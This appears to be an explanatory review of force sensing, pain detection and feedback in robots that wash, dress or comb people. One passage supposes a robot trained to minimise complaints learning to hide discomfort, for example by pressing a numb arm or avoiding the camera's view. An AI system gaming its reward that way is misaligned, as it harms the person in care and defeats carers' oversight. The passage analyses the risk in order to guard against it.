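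A tactile skin's average error can be small while its error at a particular moment is much larger. Xu and colleagues give a sensing error of 0.58% of the measuring range, which is about 0.3 N for a range of 55 N. But they also found hysteresis of 3 N, meaning that the reading at a given force can differ by that much depending on the forces applied before it. For a firm hold on a leg, 3 N may hardly matter, but in gentle wiping the hysteresis could be as large as the force itself.

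After 1,000 presses on a single cell, the skin's accuracy had dropped by only 0.054%. But a robot making 200 strokes per wash would reach 1,000 in five washes, and the test did not include water or soap.

### From force at the tool to force on the person

In dressing, the robot holds the garment and may never touch the person, so its sensors measure the pull on the cloth. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this pull as a stand-in for the force on the body. This is partly justified because the forces on slow-moving cloth nearly balance, so the pull at the gripper is roughly the net pull on the person plus the weight of the cloth. But a tight cuff squeezes the arm from all sides, and those forces cancel, so the gripper's reading hardly changes.

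An older approach tried to estimate the forces on the body itself. A simulator can calculate the force at every point of a simulated arm, which no sensor can measure on a real one. Researchers trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate the forces on an arm and a leg from measurements at the tool. *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017) built on that network to let a real robot replan its movements while it pulled a sleeve up an arm. Sun and colleagues object that simulated cloth does not produce accurate enough forces. They write that even a simulator tuned to one known garment on a body in a fixed pose still makes large errors when the garment deforms in ways not covered by the tuning data.

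They therefore trained their force model on real dressing trials. It takes in the shape of the scene from a camera, the most recent forces and a proposed movement, and predicts the force at the gripper one step later. During dressing, the program goes through four steps:

1. It draws a set of possible movements, some at random and some from a controller trained on simulated images.
2. It predicts the force that each movement would cause.
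3. It discards those above a chosen limit.
4. It carries out the remaining movement that the image-trained controller rates highest, or the one with the lowest predicted force if none is below the limit.

In simulation this cut the average force violation from 45.45 to 2.65, in units that do not correspond to newtons, while the share of the arm the robot dressed fell only from 77% to 74%. The people and simulated bodies in this work held their arms still. When Hao and colleagues tested the same method on moving arms in another simulator, it covered only 37% of the upper arm, about as much as a controller without force information. Their own method, which feeds the measured force directly into the controller, covered 64%. They explain that predicting the next force is less useful when nobody knows where the arm will be.

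The model learns to predict the force at the gripper, so even a perfectly accurate prediction could miss the tight cuff. To find the error on the body, someone would have to put sensors between the garment and the skin.

Researchers have come closer to measuring force in hair care, at least on a mannequin. In *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (2021), people judged a robot combing a wig, and those who commented on force most often said it seemed to use too much. *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (Yoo, Dennler and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot hand that measures force using two silicone fingers that bend when they press on something. A depth camera at the wrist records how far the fingers bend, the motors' electric current indicates the tension in the cords that move them, and a neural network combines the two into a force estimate.

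The researchers compared the estimates with readings from a force sensor under a mannequin head, using three different wigs. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.29 to 0.32 N with motor current alone, 0.14 to 0.19 N with the camera alone, and 0.11 to 0.16 N with both. The error with both is about 6 to 8% of the 2 N that the robot aimed to apply.

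This is a good result for total force on a hard, fixed head, but it doesn't include the error for pressure at any one point. The 12 volunteers who later tried the robot, aged 20 to 27, had no sensor under their hair. They rated the version with force feedback as more effective in patting, combing and grasping, but their comfort ratings differed significantly only for grasping. Without force feedback the hand sometimes failed to reach the scalp properly, and some people found that just as comfortable, so a robot can get a high comfort score without doing its job.

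### RABBIT and its successors

*RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses several of these sensors to wash, rinse and dry a forearm. A camera above the bed locates the arm, then a colour camera and a thermal camera on the robot photograph it. The robot uses both because wet skin can look dry in a colour image but appears cooler in a thermal one. Software labels each part of the image as dry skin, water, soap or background, and plans strokes over the area that needs treatment. To train the software, the researchers painted a mannequin arm in six skin tones and warmed it to body temperature with an electric blanket.

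RABBIT washes and rinses with long, firm strokes. It dries by patting the skin, lifting the tool each time it moves along. Care guidance recommends patting for people whose skin blisters or tears easily after long periods in a bed or wheelchair. RABBIT cannot detect fragile skin, but patting removes most of the drag whether or not the robot can measure it.

The robot estimates force with a sensor in its gripper, which again films a soft surface as it deforms. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that such cheap sensors can give noisy, inaccurate readings, so they also built a safeguard into the hardware. Their washing tool, Scrubby, has two plates joined by a weak spring at each corner, with sponges underneath. If one side touches the arm first, the lower plate tilts to lie against it, which makes a pressure of 40 N per square centimetre, as in the earlier example, much less likely.

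Eleven volunteers without mobility limitations and one person with multiple sclerosis tried RABBIT. Before the main trials, the researchers adjusted the force if someone found the starting value uncomfortable. Participants rated the comfort of the full wash at 4.83 out of 5 on average. These ratings are opinions about a few short sessions on one forearm and do not measure how accurately the robot controlled the force on the skin. The soap and water left under the arm, where neither the tool nor the camera could reach, bothered the person with multiple sclerosis most. RABBIT also planned each stroke from a single picture, so it could not adapt its plan to a tremor.

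Later systems address different parts of this list. The soft fingers in *SkinGrip* (2024) use capacitive sensing to wrap round a limb and keep their whole surface in contact with it, whereas RABBIT used a flat tool. VTTB, a 2024 method that He and colleagues mention, learned bed bathing on medical mannequins from demonstrations, using vision and touch. Xu and colleagues tested their arm covering with 15 blindfolded volunteers. The robot lifted each volunteer's left leg by the ankle, and 14 of them preferred the covering to a version with less padding. The covering recorded forces during these lifts, but the researchers left using them to steer the arm for future work. *PrioriTouch* extended bed bathing to contact along the whole robot arm, in a study with eight volunteers. The mannequin-washing hand by Lakshmipathy and colleagues has richer touch data than RABBIT.

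### Protection when the measurements are wrong

Scrubby's springs are an example of passive compliance, which means the tool gives way because of how it is built, without needing a sensor or a computer to respond first. Yoo and colleagues measured how much this can help by pushing a rigid gripper and their soft hand into the mannequin's hair to the same depths.

| Depth into the hair | Peak force, rigid gripper | Peak force, soft hand |
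|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1.11 N | 1.09 N |
| 4 mm | 3.38 N | 1.38 N |
| 6 mm | 7.67 N | 1.98 N |

If the robot misjudges the head's position by 4 mm and goes to a depth of 6 mm instead of 2 mm, the rigid gripper adds 6.6 N of force, while the soft hand adds 0.9 N. In this test, the soft hand grasped only about 10% less hair at the greatest depth.

Compliance also makes a slow reaction less dangerous. If a tool of stiffness k moves into the body at speed v, and the robot needs time t to respond, the force grows in the meantime by about

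ΔF = k × v × t

Averaged over the table, the stiffness is 1.6 N per millimetre for the rigid gripper and 0.2 N per millimetre for the soft hand. Yoo and colleagues estimated the force roughly every tenth of a second. If the head moves towards the robot at 20 mm per second for that long before the robot reacts, the force rises by about 3.3 N with the rigid gripper and 0.4 N with the soft hand. Hao and colleagues' robot took about a second to choose each movement. In the meantime, a fast program made the arm yield like a spring when something pushed against it.

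The other protection is force control, in which the software compares the measured force with a target and moves the tool in or out to reduce the difference. RABBIT runs this loop 1,000 times a second, and once the tool touches the skin, holding the target force takes priority over reaching the planned depth. If the person's arm is a centimetre higher than expected, it still receives about the same force, whereas a robot that only followed positions would press harder.

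But force control fails when its sensor is wrong. If the reading is 1.5 N too low and the target is 2 N, the robot presses with 3.5 N. Lakshmipathy and colleagues had a worse failure on their mannequin. Friction sometimes curled the soft fingers during a wipe so that they could no longer produce the expected pressure, and the controller drove the arm further into the body. The researchers added a time limit after which the attempt ends. When the robot replayed the movement without feedback, it pressed too hard for most of the wipe but avoided this failure, because the arm kept moving and the fingers could spring back.

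Neither protection can correct a target that is too high for the person. If the robot's software wrongly sets the target at 30 N for the woman who bruises at 25 N, a good controller will still deliver 30 N. A soft pad may lower the pressure by spreading the force, but it will not stop the drag or shorten the contact. Only weak springs could limit the force regardless of the software's estimate. For example, hypothetical springs with a stiffness of 0.2 N per millimetre and 20 mm of travel could not press with more than 4 N until they were fully compressed. That would be enough for wiping but not for steadying someone's body. Lakshmipathy and colleagues suggest giving a bathing robot two different hands, a strong one to hold and a faster, weaker one to wipe.

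## What can the robot learn from a wince, a complaint or silence?

Force sensors can show that a cloth pressed on the woman's arm with 3 N, but not whether it hurt. For that, the robot needs her reactions, such as a wince, a cry, an arm pulled away or a sentence. Each of these works like an imperfect measuring instrument, and three numbers describe its faults:

- The miss rate is the share of painful touches after which the reaction does not appear.
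- The false-alarm rate is the share of painless touches after which it appears anyway.
- The delay is the time between the touch and the reaction.

When a talkative person clearly says "that hurts", they usually have a reason. A frown may appear before a complaint, but people frown for many reasons, and software that detects frowns also makes mistakes.

### How software scores pain in a face

The Facial Action Coding System is a catalogue of 46 small facial movements, called action units, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 4 (AU4), for example, is a lowering of the brow. Trained coders use the system to describe an expression without guessing at the feeling behind it.

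Two psychologists, Prkachin and Solomon, combined six units that regularly accompany pain into a single score, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI). Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, give the formula:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU6 raises the cheeks, AU7 tightens the eyelids, AU9 wrinkles the nose and AU10 raises the upper lip. The coder rates each of these movements, and the lowered brow, from 0 to 5. AU43 is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if open. "Max" means that only the stronger movement of each pair counts, so the total runs from 0 to 16. Suppose the woman lowers her brow (2), raises her cheeks slightly (1), tightens her eyelids (3), wrinkles her nose slightly (1), keeps her upper lip still (0) and shuts her eyes (1). Her score is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7.

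Other feelings use the same muscles as pain. Joy raises the cheeks and sadness lowers the brow. Taati and colleagues used an image generator to make 10,710 portraits, then scored them with a commercial program that detects action units. On average, faces in pain scored 6.7, faces that were talking, laughing or smiling scored 4.3, and neutral faces scored 2.9. An alarm set at 4 points would therefore go off for many people who were chatting happily while being washed.

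### How well detectors work on older faces

A newer kind of detector compares the person's face with a picture of the same face at rest, instead of using separate action units. This helps with older people, because deep wrinkles or a drooping eyelid appear in both pictures and largely cancel out. Taati and colleagues tested the leading detector of this kind on videos of 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes.

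They measured how often the detector scores a randomly chosen face in pain higher than a randomly chosen face without pain. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Faces | Pain face gets the higher score |
|---|---|
| Real older adults with dementia | 79% |
| Real older adults without dementia | 76% |
| Synthetic faces aged 20–35 | 73% |
| Synthetic faces aged 75–93 | 66% |
| Synthetic older women | 71% |
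| Synthetic older men | 65% |
| Synthetic older Middle Eastern people | 69% |
| Synthetic older East Asian people | 62% |

A review, *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, gives higher figures for the same detector on real people, 86% for those with dementia and 85% for those without. On either set of figures, dementia itself does not seem to stop the detector from working. The review also cites earlier work in which people with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than people without it, so facial expressions may still reveal pain when a person can no longer describe it.

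The percentages in the table make the detector look more reliable than it would seem to a patient. Only 12.5% of the frames from the real videos showed pain. On average across possible alarm settings, about 35% of the frames the detector flagged showed pain, which is nearly three times better than chance but still means most alarms were false. Adding synthetic older faces to the training data raised the figure to 37%. "Pain" here also means that trained coders saw pain in the face, so someone who hurts without showing it is counted as pain-free.

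There are too few real videos to compare groups. The synthetic faces make such comparisons possible, but the results depend on how an image generator draws pain. Taati and colleagues think the detector did worst on older East Asian faces because its training videos contained few such people. The commercial program failed to find any face in 1.2% of neutral images and 12.4% of images showing pain. Among the images showing pain, it missed 30% of Black faces and 3.6% of White ones. With these images, a robot that treated "no face found" as "no pain" would overlook pain more often in Black faces than in White ones.

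Software that recognises emotions in general is also less accurate on older faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five programs on photographs of 171 adults posing various expressions. The programs were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but only by 8.6 points. Two of the programs, both trained on the same collection of internet photographs, classified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. The emotions were posed and did not include pain, but a washing robot that relied on such a program might mistake a resting woman's expression for distress. The fault seems fixable, because the age gap shrank to 4 points or less when Wang retrained only the last stage of each program on older faces.

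In *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*, Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the face-comparing detector live in a laboratory while older adults living in the community underwent three safe temperature-based pain tests. It worked better on intense expressions than on faint ones, and better for women than for men. A care robot would mostly need to notice the faint ones, before a touch became very painful.

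The robot's arm may also block the camera's view of the woman's face, or she may turn her head away. *Pain Expressions in Dementia* found that human coders could reliably identify pain from both the side and the front. A profile view therefore contains enough information to identify pain, although software would still have to be trained to use it.

### Do the signs predict pain, or define it?

The largest collections of pain assessments come from PainChek, a phone app for care homes. The app uses the phone's camera to detect nine facial action units, and a carer answers yes or no to 33 questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each of the 42 signs adds one point if present. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

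*Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) analysed 22,194 of these assessments, covering 3,144 people with dementia whose average age was 83. The most common facial sign in severe pain was tightened eyelids, which appeared in 48.6% of the assessments that found severe pain. A robot that watched only for this sign would have missed more than half of those cases. The sign also appeared in 10.7% of the assessments that found no pain. Far more assessments found no pain than severe pain, so tightened eyelids appeared 1,786 times without pain and 282 times with severe pain.

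A mouth stretched sideways was rarer than tightened eyelids but was better evidence of severe pain. It appeared in 21.2% of severe-pain assessments and 1.7% of those without pain, so it was about 12 times as common in severe pain. Tightened eyelids were only 4.5 times as common in severe pain as in no pain.

A far larger analysis in *Age and Ageing* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 people with advanced dementia. The odds of a higher pain level were 27.9 times as high when distress was present as when it was absent. This odds ratio was 18.7 for restlessness, 13.5 for resisting care and 4.6 for the stretched mouth. Resisting care matters most to a washing robot, because people may push the cloth away during a wash. The odds ratio alone doesn't justify programming the robot to treat every such push as strong evidence of pain.

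But these signs are also part of the pain score they are supposed to predict. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, which draws on the same 2.1 million assessments, explains that the app calculates the score from the 42 signs. Resisting care adds a point, so it is bound to be more common at higher scores, even if it has nothing to do with pain.

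If a checklist had 42 signs that were unrelated to each other, each present in 12% of assessments, the average score would be about 5, as it was in the 2022 data. The presence of any one sign would still double the odds of a score of 7 or more and triple the odds of a score of 12 or more, only because that sign adds a point to the score.

The ratios for distress and resisting care are much larger than two or three, so those signs must also tend to occur with others on the list. Pain is not necessarily the cause, since a frightened or confused person may cry out, breathe fast, grow restless and push the carer away without being in pain. The company that makes the app funded the 2026 study.

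Atee and colleagues removed part of the circularity by leaving the facial points out of the score. With the full score, people with tightened eyelids averaged 7.6 points and people without them 4.5. Without the facial points, the averages were 5.0 and 3.6. More than half of the difference had come from counting the face on both sides of the comparison. The remaining 1.4-point difference still showed a real link between the face and the carer's answers about everything else.

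A fairer test compares the app's result with the judgement of someone who has not seen it. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page, describes such a trial with 103 residents of five American nursing homes. One rater used the app while another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observation checklist. They agreed in 93% of cases with no pain, 69% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83% with severe pain. Agreement on mild pain, which a robot should notice first, fell below the trial's target.

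When raters repeated the app's assessment, overall agreement was 67%. Only 25% of severe results were severe again, although there were few such cases. If a score can change category when the person hasn't changed, a robot cannot conclude much from a small rise after one stroke of the cloth. PainChek reports that age and race did not affect the results, but also that the residents were less diverse than the American population. A trial of this size could easily miss differences like those in the synthetic faces.

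The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised the app as an aid for trained health workers, not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. Its order lists false positives and false negatives among the risks. A robot that changed its force based on the score alone would be using the app in a way the FDA did not authorise.

### Why most detected winces may be false alarms

Suppose a robot watches for tightened eyelids during a wash of 200 strokes, two of which hurt. If the rates from the 2022 study apply to single strokes, the person's eyelids will tighten after 48.6% of the painful strokes, or about one, and after 10.7% of the 198 painless strokes, or about 21. About 21 of the 22 winces the robot detects would be false alarms.

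The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, gives the probability that a touch hurt once the robot has detected a wince:

P(hurt | wince) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of touches that hurt (the base rate), s is the share of painful touches that produce a detected wince, and f is the share of painless touches that produce one (the false-alarm rate). With b = 0.01, s = 0.486 and f = 0.107, 4.4% of detected winces would come from painful touches. If 10% of touches hurt, that share would be about 34%.

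The study's rates describe whole assessments, not single strokes, so the example shows only the rough size of the problem. A much better detector would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If 1% of strokes were painful, and the detector caught 90% of those but also flagged 2% of painless strokes, more than two thirds of its alarms would still be false. For at least half its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of painless strokes.

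Repeated winces are weaker evidence of pain than they seem, because false alarms on the same face are rarely independent. Two independent detections would raise the probability of pain from 1% to about 17%. But if the woman's eyelids are always a little tight, or the bathroom light makes her squint, the detector can make the same mistake on every stroke. Comparing how often she winces at 2 N and at 4 N, in the same light and at the same spot, would be more informative.

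Even when the detector is right about pain, the woman may be wincing because the robot is lifting her arm, not because of the cloth. Hoti and colleagues found that the odds of higher pain were 2.5 times as high after movement as at rest. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, observed 156 residents during activities such as bathing or turning in bed. Those with diseases of the muscles or joints were more than five times as likely to show pain.

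So the robot should react to a wince at once but learn from it slowly. Easing off for a few seconds does little harm and may spare her pain. But if the robot also cut her stored 3 N limit by 5% after each of the 22 winces, the limit would be below 1 N by the end of a single wash, and the cloth would barely touch her.

### Complaints, numbers, choices and stop buttons

The robot can learn things from a person's words that it cannot learn from their face, such as where it hurts. In *PrioriTouch*, software turns a spoken complaint into a body part and one of four requests: much less force, a little less, a little more or much more. For example, "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes "abdomen, a little less". Because the software identifies the body part, the robot does not have to work out which of several contacts the person means.

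This format has no place for complaints such as "you're dragging my skin" or "you've been pressing there too long", and lowering the force may not solve either problem. The robot also has to decide how many newtons "a little" is. One person may say "a bit" where another would say "terribly", especially if the first has spent a lifetime playing down pain.

The person could instead state the exact change in newtons. An appendix to *PrioriTouch* compares the two methods in a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person secretly performs part of what the machine appears to do. The 11 participants were aged 21 to 28 and had no mobility limitations. They sat in a wheelchair with the robot's forearm against their right arm, or lay in bed with its arm on their lower abdomen. They tried both kinds of feedback in each position and rated how mentally demanding, hurried and irritating each was.

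Ten of the 11 participants preferred describing how they felt to giving feedback in newtons, and description scored significantly better on all three ratings. This is unsurprising, since few people know what 3 N feels like. But the study measured effort, not which kind of feedback led the robot to a better force, and the participants were young people who could speak easily. The result is a good reason not to ask patients for feedback in newtons, but it doesn't show how well a robot can interpret their descriptions.

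A choice between two touches avoids both numbers and vague words. The robot wipes once at 2 N and once at 4 N, then asks which felt better. Engineers call this a pairwise preference. A common model gives the probability that the person chooses touch A over touch B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

where u stands for how pleasant each touch feels. Only the difference between the two values counts. If both touches become equally more unpleasant, the probability stays the same, so the answer cannot reveal whether either touch hurts. A woman may prefer 2 N to 4 N although both are fine, or prefer 20 N to 25 N although both bruise her. Choices can therefore help to find a comfortable force, but they say nothing about where harm begins. They also require an extra touch and enough memory to compare the two.

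People seem to notice when a robot follows their preferences. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021), in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, had able-bodied volunteers try a robot that fed them, fitted a shoe and put a jacket on them. The volunteers chose settings in advance. One setting, how much they could move their foot, changed how hard the robot pushed the shoe. Most could tell which runs used their settings, and they were more satisfied with those runs. However, they chose the settings from descriptions and did not compare two forces on their skin.

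A stop button gives the clearest signal, and the robot can react to it without having to interpret it. The volunteers in the pain-onset studies had a similar switch. The press comes slightly too late to measure the limit exactly, because the force keeps rising while the person reacts. If the force rises steadily at r newtons per second and the person takes t seconds to notice the pain and press, the measured force is too high by r × t. At 4 N per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds adds 2 N and one of 1.5 seconds adds 6 N. The robot should subtract this amount before storing the value, and raise its force slowly with anyone who reacts slowly.

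| Feedback | What the robot learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "My stomach hurts a bit" | Place, direction and rough size of the change | How many newtons "a bit" is, and whether force was the cause |
| "Three newtons less" | Exact size of the change | Whether the person can judge newtons at all |
| "The first felt better" | Which of two touches is preferable | Whether either touch hurts |
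| Stop button | That something is wrong now | What is wrong, and where |

People also press stop because they are cold or embarrassed, or because they need the toilet. If the button ends the whole wash, someone who badly wants to be clean may put up with pain instead of pressing it. A second button that means only "softer" would make it easier to object early.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Many people do not complain when something hurts, because they grew up believing they should bear pain quietly, do not want to seem ungrateful, or fear that the helper will stop coming. These motives may be weaker with a machine than with a nurse, but the patient may see the robot as belonging to the nurse. Gkikas (2024), in *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning*, notes that the relationship between the observer and the person in pain can distort the assessment,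 and that depression and anxiety change how people show pain.

Dementia makes silence even harder to interpret. In a study by Resnick and colleagues, nursing home staff had asked most residents about pain over the previous five days and recorded some pain in 13% of those they asked. Researchers who watched the residents during an activity saw signs of pain in 27%. The two methods cover different moments, so the gap is not an exact measure of under-reporting. But 13% looks low, because residents could join the study only if they had recently had pain or were being treated for it. Residents who did better on a short memory and thinking test were more likely to report pain, yet staff still relied on questions for most residents with moderate or severe cognitive impairment.

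Resnick and colleagues point out that some people avoid pain by holding still or lying in a particular position. A robot might mistake that stillness for comfort, then cause pain as soon as it moves one of the person's limbs.

Some illnesses limit how much pain a face can show. A stroke can leave one side barely able to move, and Parkinson's disease can stiffen the whole face. If a face is completely paralysed, its PSPI score stays near zero however much pain the person is in. The American PainChek trial excluded people who couldn't show facial expressions, so its results don't apply to them. For these patients, the robot should switch off the face detector rather than treat a still face as a sign that they aren't in pain.

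A long silence is especially easy to overrate. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that a certain force hurts the woman. It assumes that anyone in pain complains about one painful stroke in five, independently each time. If the force hurts, the probability of 20 strokes without a complaint is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. After 20 silent strokes, the robot puts the probability that it is hurting her at about 1%.

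Suppose that half of all patients complain at that rate and the other half never complain. The probability that a patient in pain stays silent through the same 20 strokes is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.012, or about 51%. After 20 strokes without a complaint, the probability that the force hurts her is still 34%. Even a thousand silent strokes would not bring it below one third, because the robot cannot tell from her silence whether she is a patient who never complains.

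The robot could learn more from situations in which she has reason to complain. Her silence about the cloth means more if she has complained about cold water or an awkward pillow, and very little if she hasn't objected to anything in three weeks. Studies that leave out silent people can hide this difference. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) excluded 4 of its 48 participants because they gave no feedback. That was reasonable for comparing kinds of feedback, but a care robot still has to care for a patient who gives none.

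### Which touch caused the reaction?

By the time the woman says "ow", the cloth may have moved past the spot that hurt. If the robot strokes every two seconds, two or three strokes can fall within the five seconds before she speaks, so blaming the latest one would often be wrong.

Coroiu and colleagues had a similar problem in a virtual workshop, where people judged how closely a robot passed them. They matched each piece of feedback to the moment of greatest threat in the previous five seconds. A washing robot could likewise attribute pain to the hardest stroke in the last five seconds. This rule is simple, but it would pick the wrong stroke whenever a light stroke across a sore spot caused the pain.

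A more careful method divides the blame. For each recent stroke, the robot multiplies the probability that the stroke hurt by the probability that a reaction would come after that particular delay. It also allows for causes other than touch. In this invented example, the woman has just winced:

| Possible cause | Probability that it hurt | Probability of this delay | Product | Share of the blame |
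|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N stroke, 1 second ago | 1% | 60% | 0.006 | 12% |
| 6 N stroke, 3 seconds ago | 10% | 30% | 0.030 | 60% |
| 2 N stroke, 5 seconds ago | 1% | 10% | 0.001 | 2% |
| Something else | – | – | 0.013 | 26% |

The products add up to 0.05, and dividing each by this total gives the shares. The 6 N stroke gets most of the blame, although a more recent stroke fits the timing better. There is still a 26% chance that no stroke was responsible. A separate calculation uses these shares to update the estimate of her limit.

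People take different amounts of time to react to a touch. Someone with slow speech may need several seconds to voice a complaint that someone else voices in one, so the robot should learn each person's usual delay or assume a wide range. A person can also react before the touch. If the last wash hurt, they may wince when they see the arm approaching, and a program that links reactions only to earlier actions would wrongly attribute the wince to whatever the robot had just done.

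When washing someone, the robot can make it easier to match a reaction to a stroke by waiting five seconds after any stroke that is firmer than before. If the person reacts during the wait, that is the only stroke likely to have caused it. The robot could also ask "Where did that hurt?" if the person can answer. Neither method works for soreness or bruises that appear hours later.

### Fewer complaints can mean more harm

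Engineers may be tempted to train a robot by rewarding it for every wash without a complaint. The expected number of complaints is

complaints = harmful touches × probability of a complaint about each

A robot rewarded for fewer complaints can earn the same reward by causing less harm or by making complaints less likely. Suppose one way of washing causes 2 harmful touches, each with a 50% chance of a complaint, and another causes 10, each with a 5% chance. The first leads to one complaint on average and the second to half a complaint, so the robot would settle on the second, which causes five times as many harmful touches.

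A learning program tries variations and keeps those that earn more reward, so the robot could learn to hide her discomfort without any intention to deceive. It might earn more by pressing on the numb arm instead of the sensitive one, washing her when she is drowsy, or working from an angle where the camera cannot see her face. It might also wash so lightly that she never objects but doesn't get clean. These are predictions from how such programs learn, and researchers have not observed them in a care robot.

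The reward in *PrioriTouch* avoids the simplest form of this mistake. It depends partly on whether the robot prioritizes the body part the person complained about, and partly on how far the force exceeds the person's comfort limits. *PrioriTouch* also reports both the number of complaints and the number of times the force exceeded those limits. This is a sound check in simulation, because the program knows the simulated person's true limits.

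That simulated person also gives unusually helpful feedback. The program compares the force on each body part with its limit and produces a complaint when the force is too high. If the force exceeds several limits, the complaint is usually about the part with the highest priority. The simulated person never holds back a complaint out of politeness or complains about something unrelated to force, such as the cold. With a real patient, the robot has to estimate the limits from complaints. If she never complains about too much force, the robot has no reason to lower an estimate that is too high, and the penalty for exceeding that limit does little to protect her.

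It would be safer to penalise the robot for estimated harm rather than for complaints, and to treat complaints as useful information. Someone other than the robot, such as a nurse who looks at the skin, also has to check for harm. If complaints become rarer while the forces stay the same, the person's carers should find out why before anyone counts the change as an improvement.

### When should the robot ask?

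Frequent requests for feedback produce more answers, but not necessarily better ones. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot kept enough distance. One group could open the feedback panel whenever they liked, and the other saw it after every third crate.

The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 answers, compared with 5.2 in the other group, with no clear difference in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the others, and they were a poorer guide to how safe people said they had felt. The prompts may have caught people at a good moment, just after finishing a job. The experiment tested distance, not touch, and its participants were healthy adults. Still, it suggests that a washing robot should let the patient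 object at any time rather than rely on a routine "Was that all right?" at the end.

The robot should ask the person a question when the answer could change what it does next. Suppose we count hurting her as a loss of 10 points, needlessly wiping too softly as a loss of 1, and bothering her with a question as a loss of 0.3. These numbers are invented. We write p for the probability that the planned force would hurt her.

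- Carrying on without asking costs 10p on average.
- Lowering the force without asking costs 1 − p.
- Asking costs 0.3, if she always answers truthfully.

The robot should ask when p is between 3% and 70%, carry on when p is lower, and press less when p is higher.

If she politely says "it's fine" half the time when the touch would hurt, asking becomes less useful. Its expected loss is now 0.3 + 5p, because half of the painful touches go ahead anyway. Asking is then best only when the chance of pain is between 6% and about 12%. Above 12%, the robot should lower the force without asking. The less likely a person is to speak up, the lower the chance of pain at which the robot should do this.

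Good times for the robot to ask about pressure would be before the first firm stroke on a new part of the body, after a wince that could have several causes, and at the start of a wash if the person has a new medicine or had a bad night. "Softer, the same or firmer?" is a better question than "Is that all right?", which invites a polite yes, because it makes each answer equally easy. If the person does not answer, the robot should not take that as agreement. It should press more lightly or stop, and ask a carer who knows how that person shows pain.

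## How does the robot estimate one person's limit from a few signals?

A washing robot has to choose a force for its first stroke on a new patient before she has reacted to anything, so its program needs a starting estimate of her limit. The program then adjusts that estimate a little after each wince, complaint or silence. The calculation takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers for it.

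### Before the first stroke

The robot can start from the forces at which other people feel pain. In the pain-onset study of working-age adults, half the women felt pain on the upper-arm bone by 41 N, and the most sensitive 5% felt it by 20 N. The robot could use that whole distribution as its prior for any woman's upper arm.

*PrioriTouch* draws on the same study but starts with a single number for each body part:

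starting limit = 0.7 × pain limit × S

The pain limit is the one the study proposed for that place on the body. S comes from a survey in which 98 people aged 32 to 77, many with disabilities, rated how they would feel about a robot touching 37 regions of the body. For each body part, S is the number of people who selected it divided by the number who selected the most popular part. Arms and backs scored high, and hardly anyone chose the buttocks or genitals.

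S measures how willing people are to be touched somewhere, not how much force that part of the body can bear. Someone may welcome help washing their back even though the skin there tears easily. The researchers call the factor of 0.7 conservative, but forces at the proposed pain limits already hurt most women. If S is 1 for the upper arm and the pain limit is the 70 N proposed for slow contact, the robot starts at 49 N. According to the pain-onset distribution, that force would hurt two women in three.

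Medical records can make the starting estimate more personal. In *Effects of bed baths with weak wiping pressure*, Shishido and Yano (2026) checked the hospital records of older heart patients for factors that earlier research had linked to weaker skin: steroids, blood thinners, diuretics, cancer treatment, dialysis, poor nutrition, smoking and sun exposure. A robot could use these factors to decide whether to raise or lower its estimate, but not by how much, because the study did not measure what load injures people with each factor.

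A sensible first pressure is the one used in the same study, 10 to 20 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), or about 0.13 to 0.27 N per square centimetre. On a sponge that touches 20 square centimetres of skin, this is a force of 2.7 to 5.3 N. The researchers wiped the shins and forearms of 27 patients, whose average age was 83, and by the next day found no lasting damage to the skin barrier, the outer layer that holds water in and keeps irritants out. The patients had only one such wash with each kind of towel, and the study excluded people with dementia or a skin disease.

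### What can the robot copy from human carers?

A nurse who has washed the woman for months knows things that are not in the woman's records, and could press on the robot's sponge to show how firmly she washes her. In *Minimum wiping pressure and number of wipes that can remove dirt* (2023), Konya, Nishiya and colleagues measured how hard 101 nurses pressed as they wiped the forearm of a healthy stand-in patient. The nurses pressed more lightly when asked to imagine fragile skin and harder when asked to imagine heavy soiling, so most of them could give a useful demonstration.

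About 5% of the nurses pressed far harder or wiped far more often than the rest, some even when they were supposed to be gentle. Ten of the 101 nurses had seen skin problems during bed baths, and four of those ten were among the outliers. A robot that learned from only one nurse might learn from an outlier.

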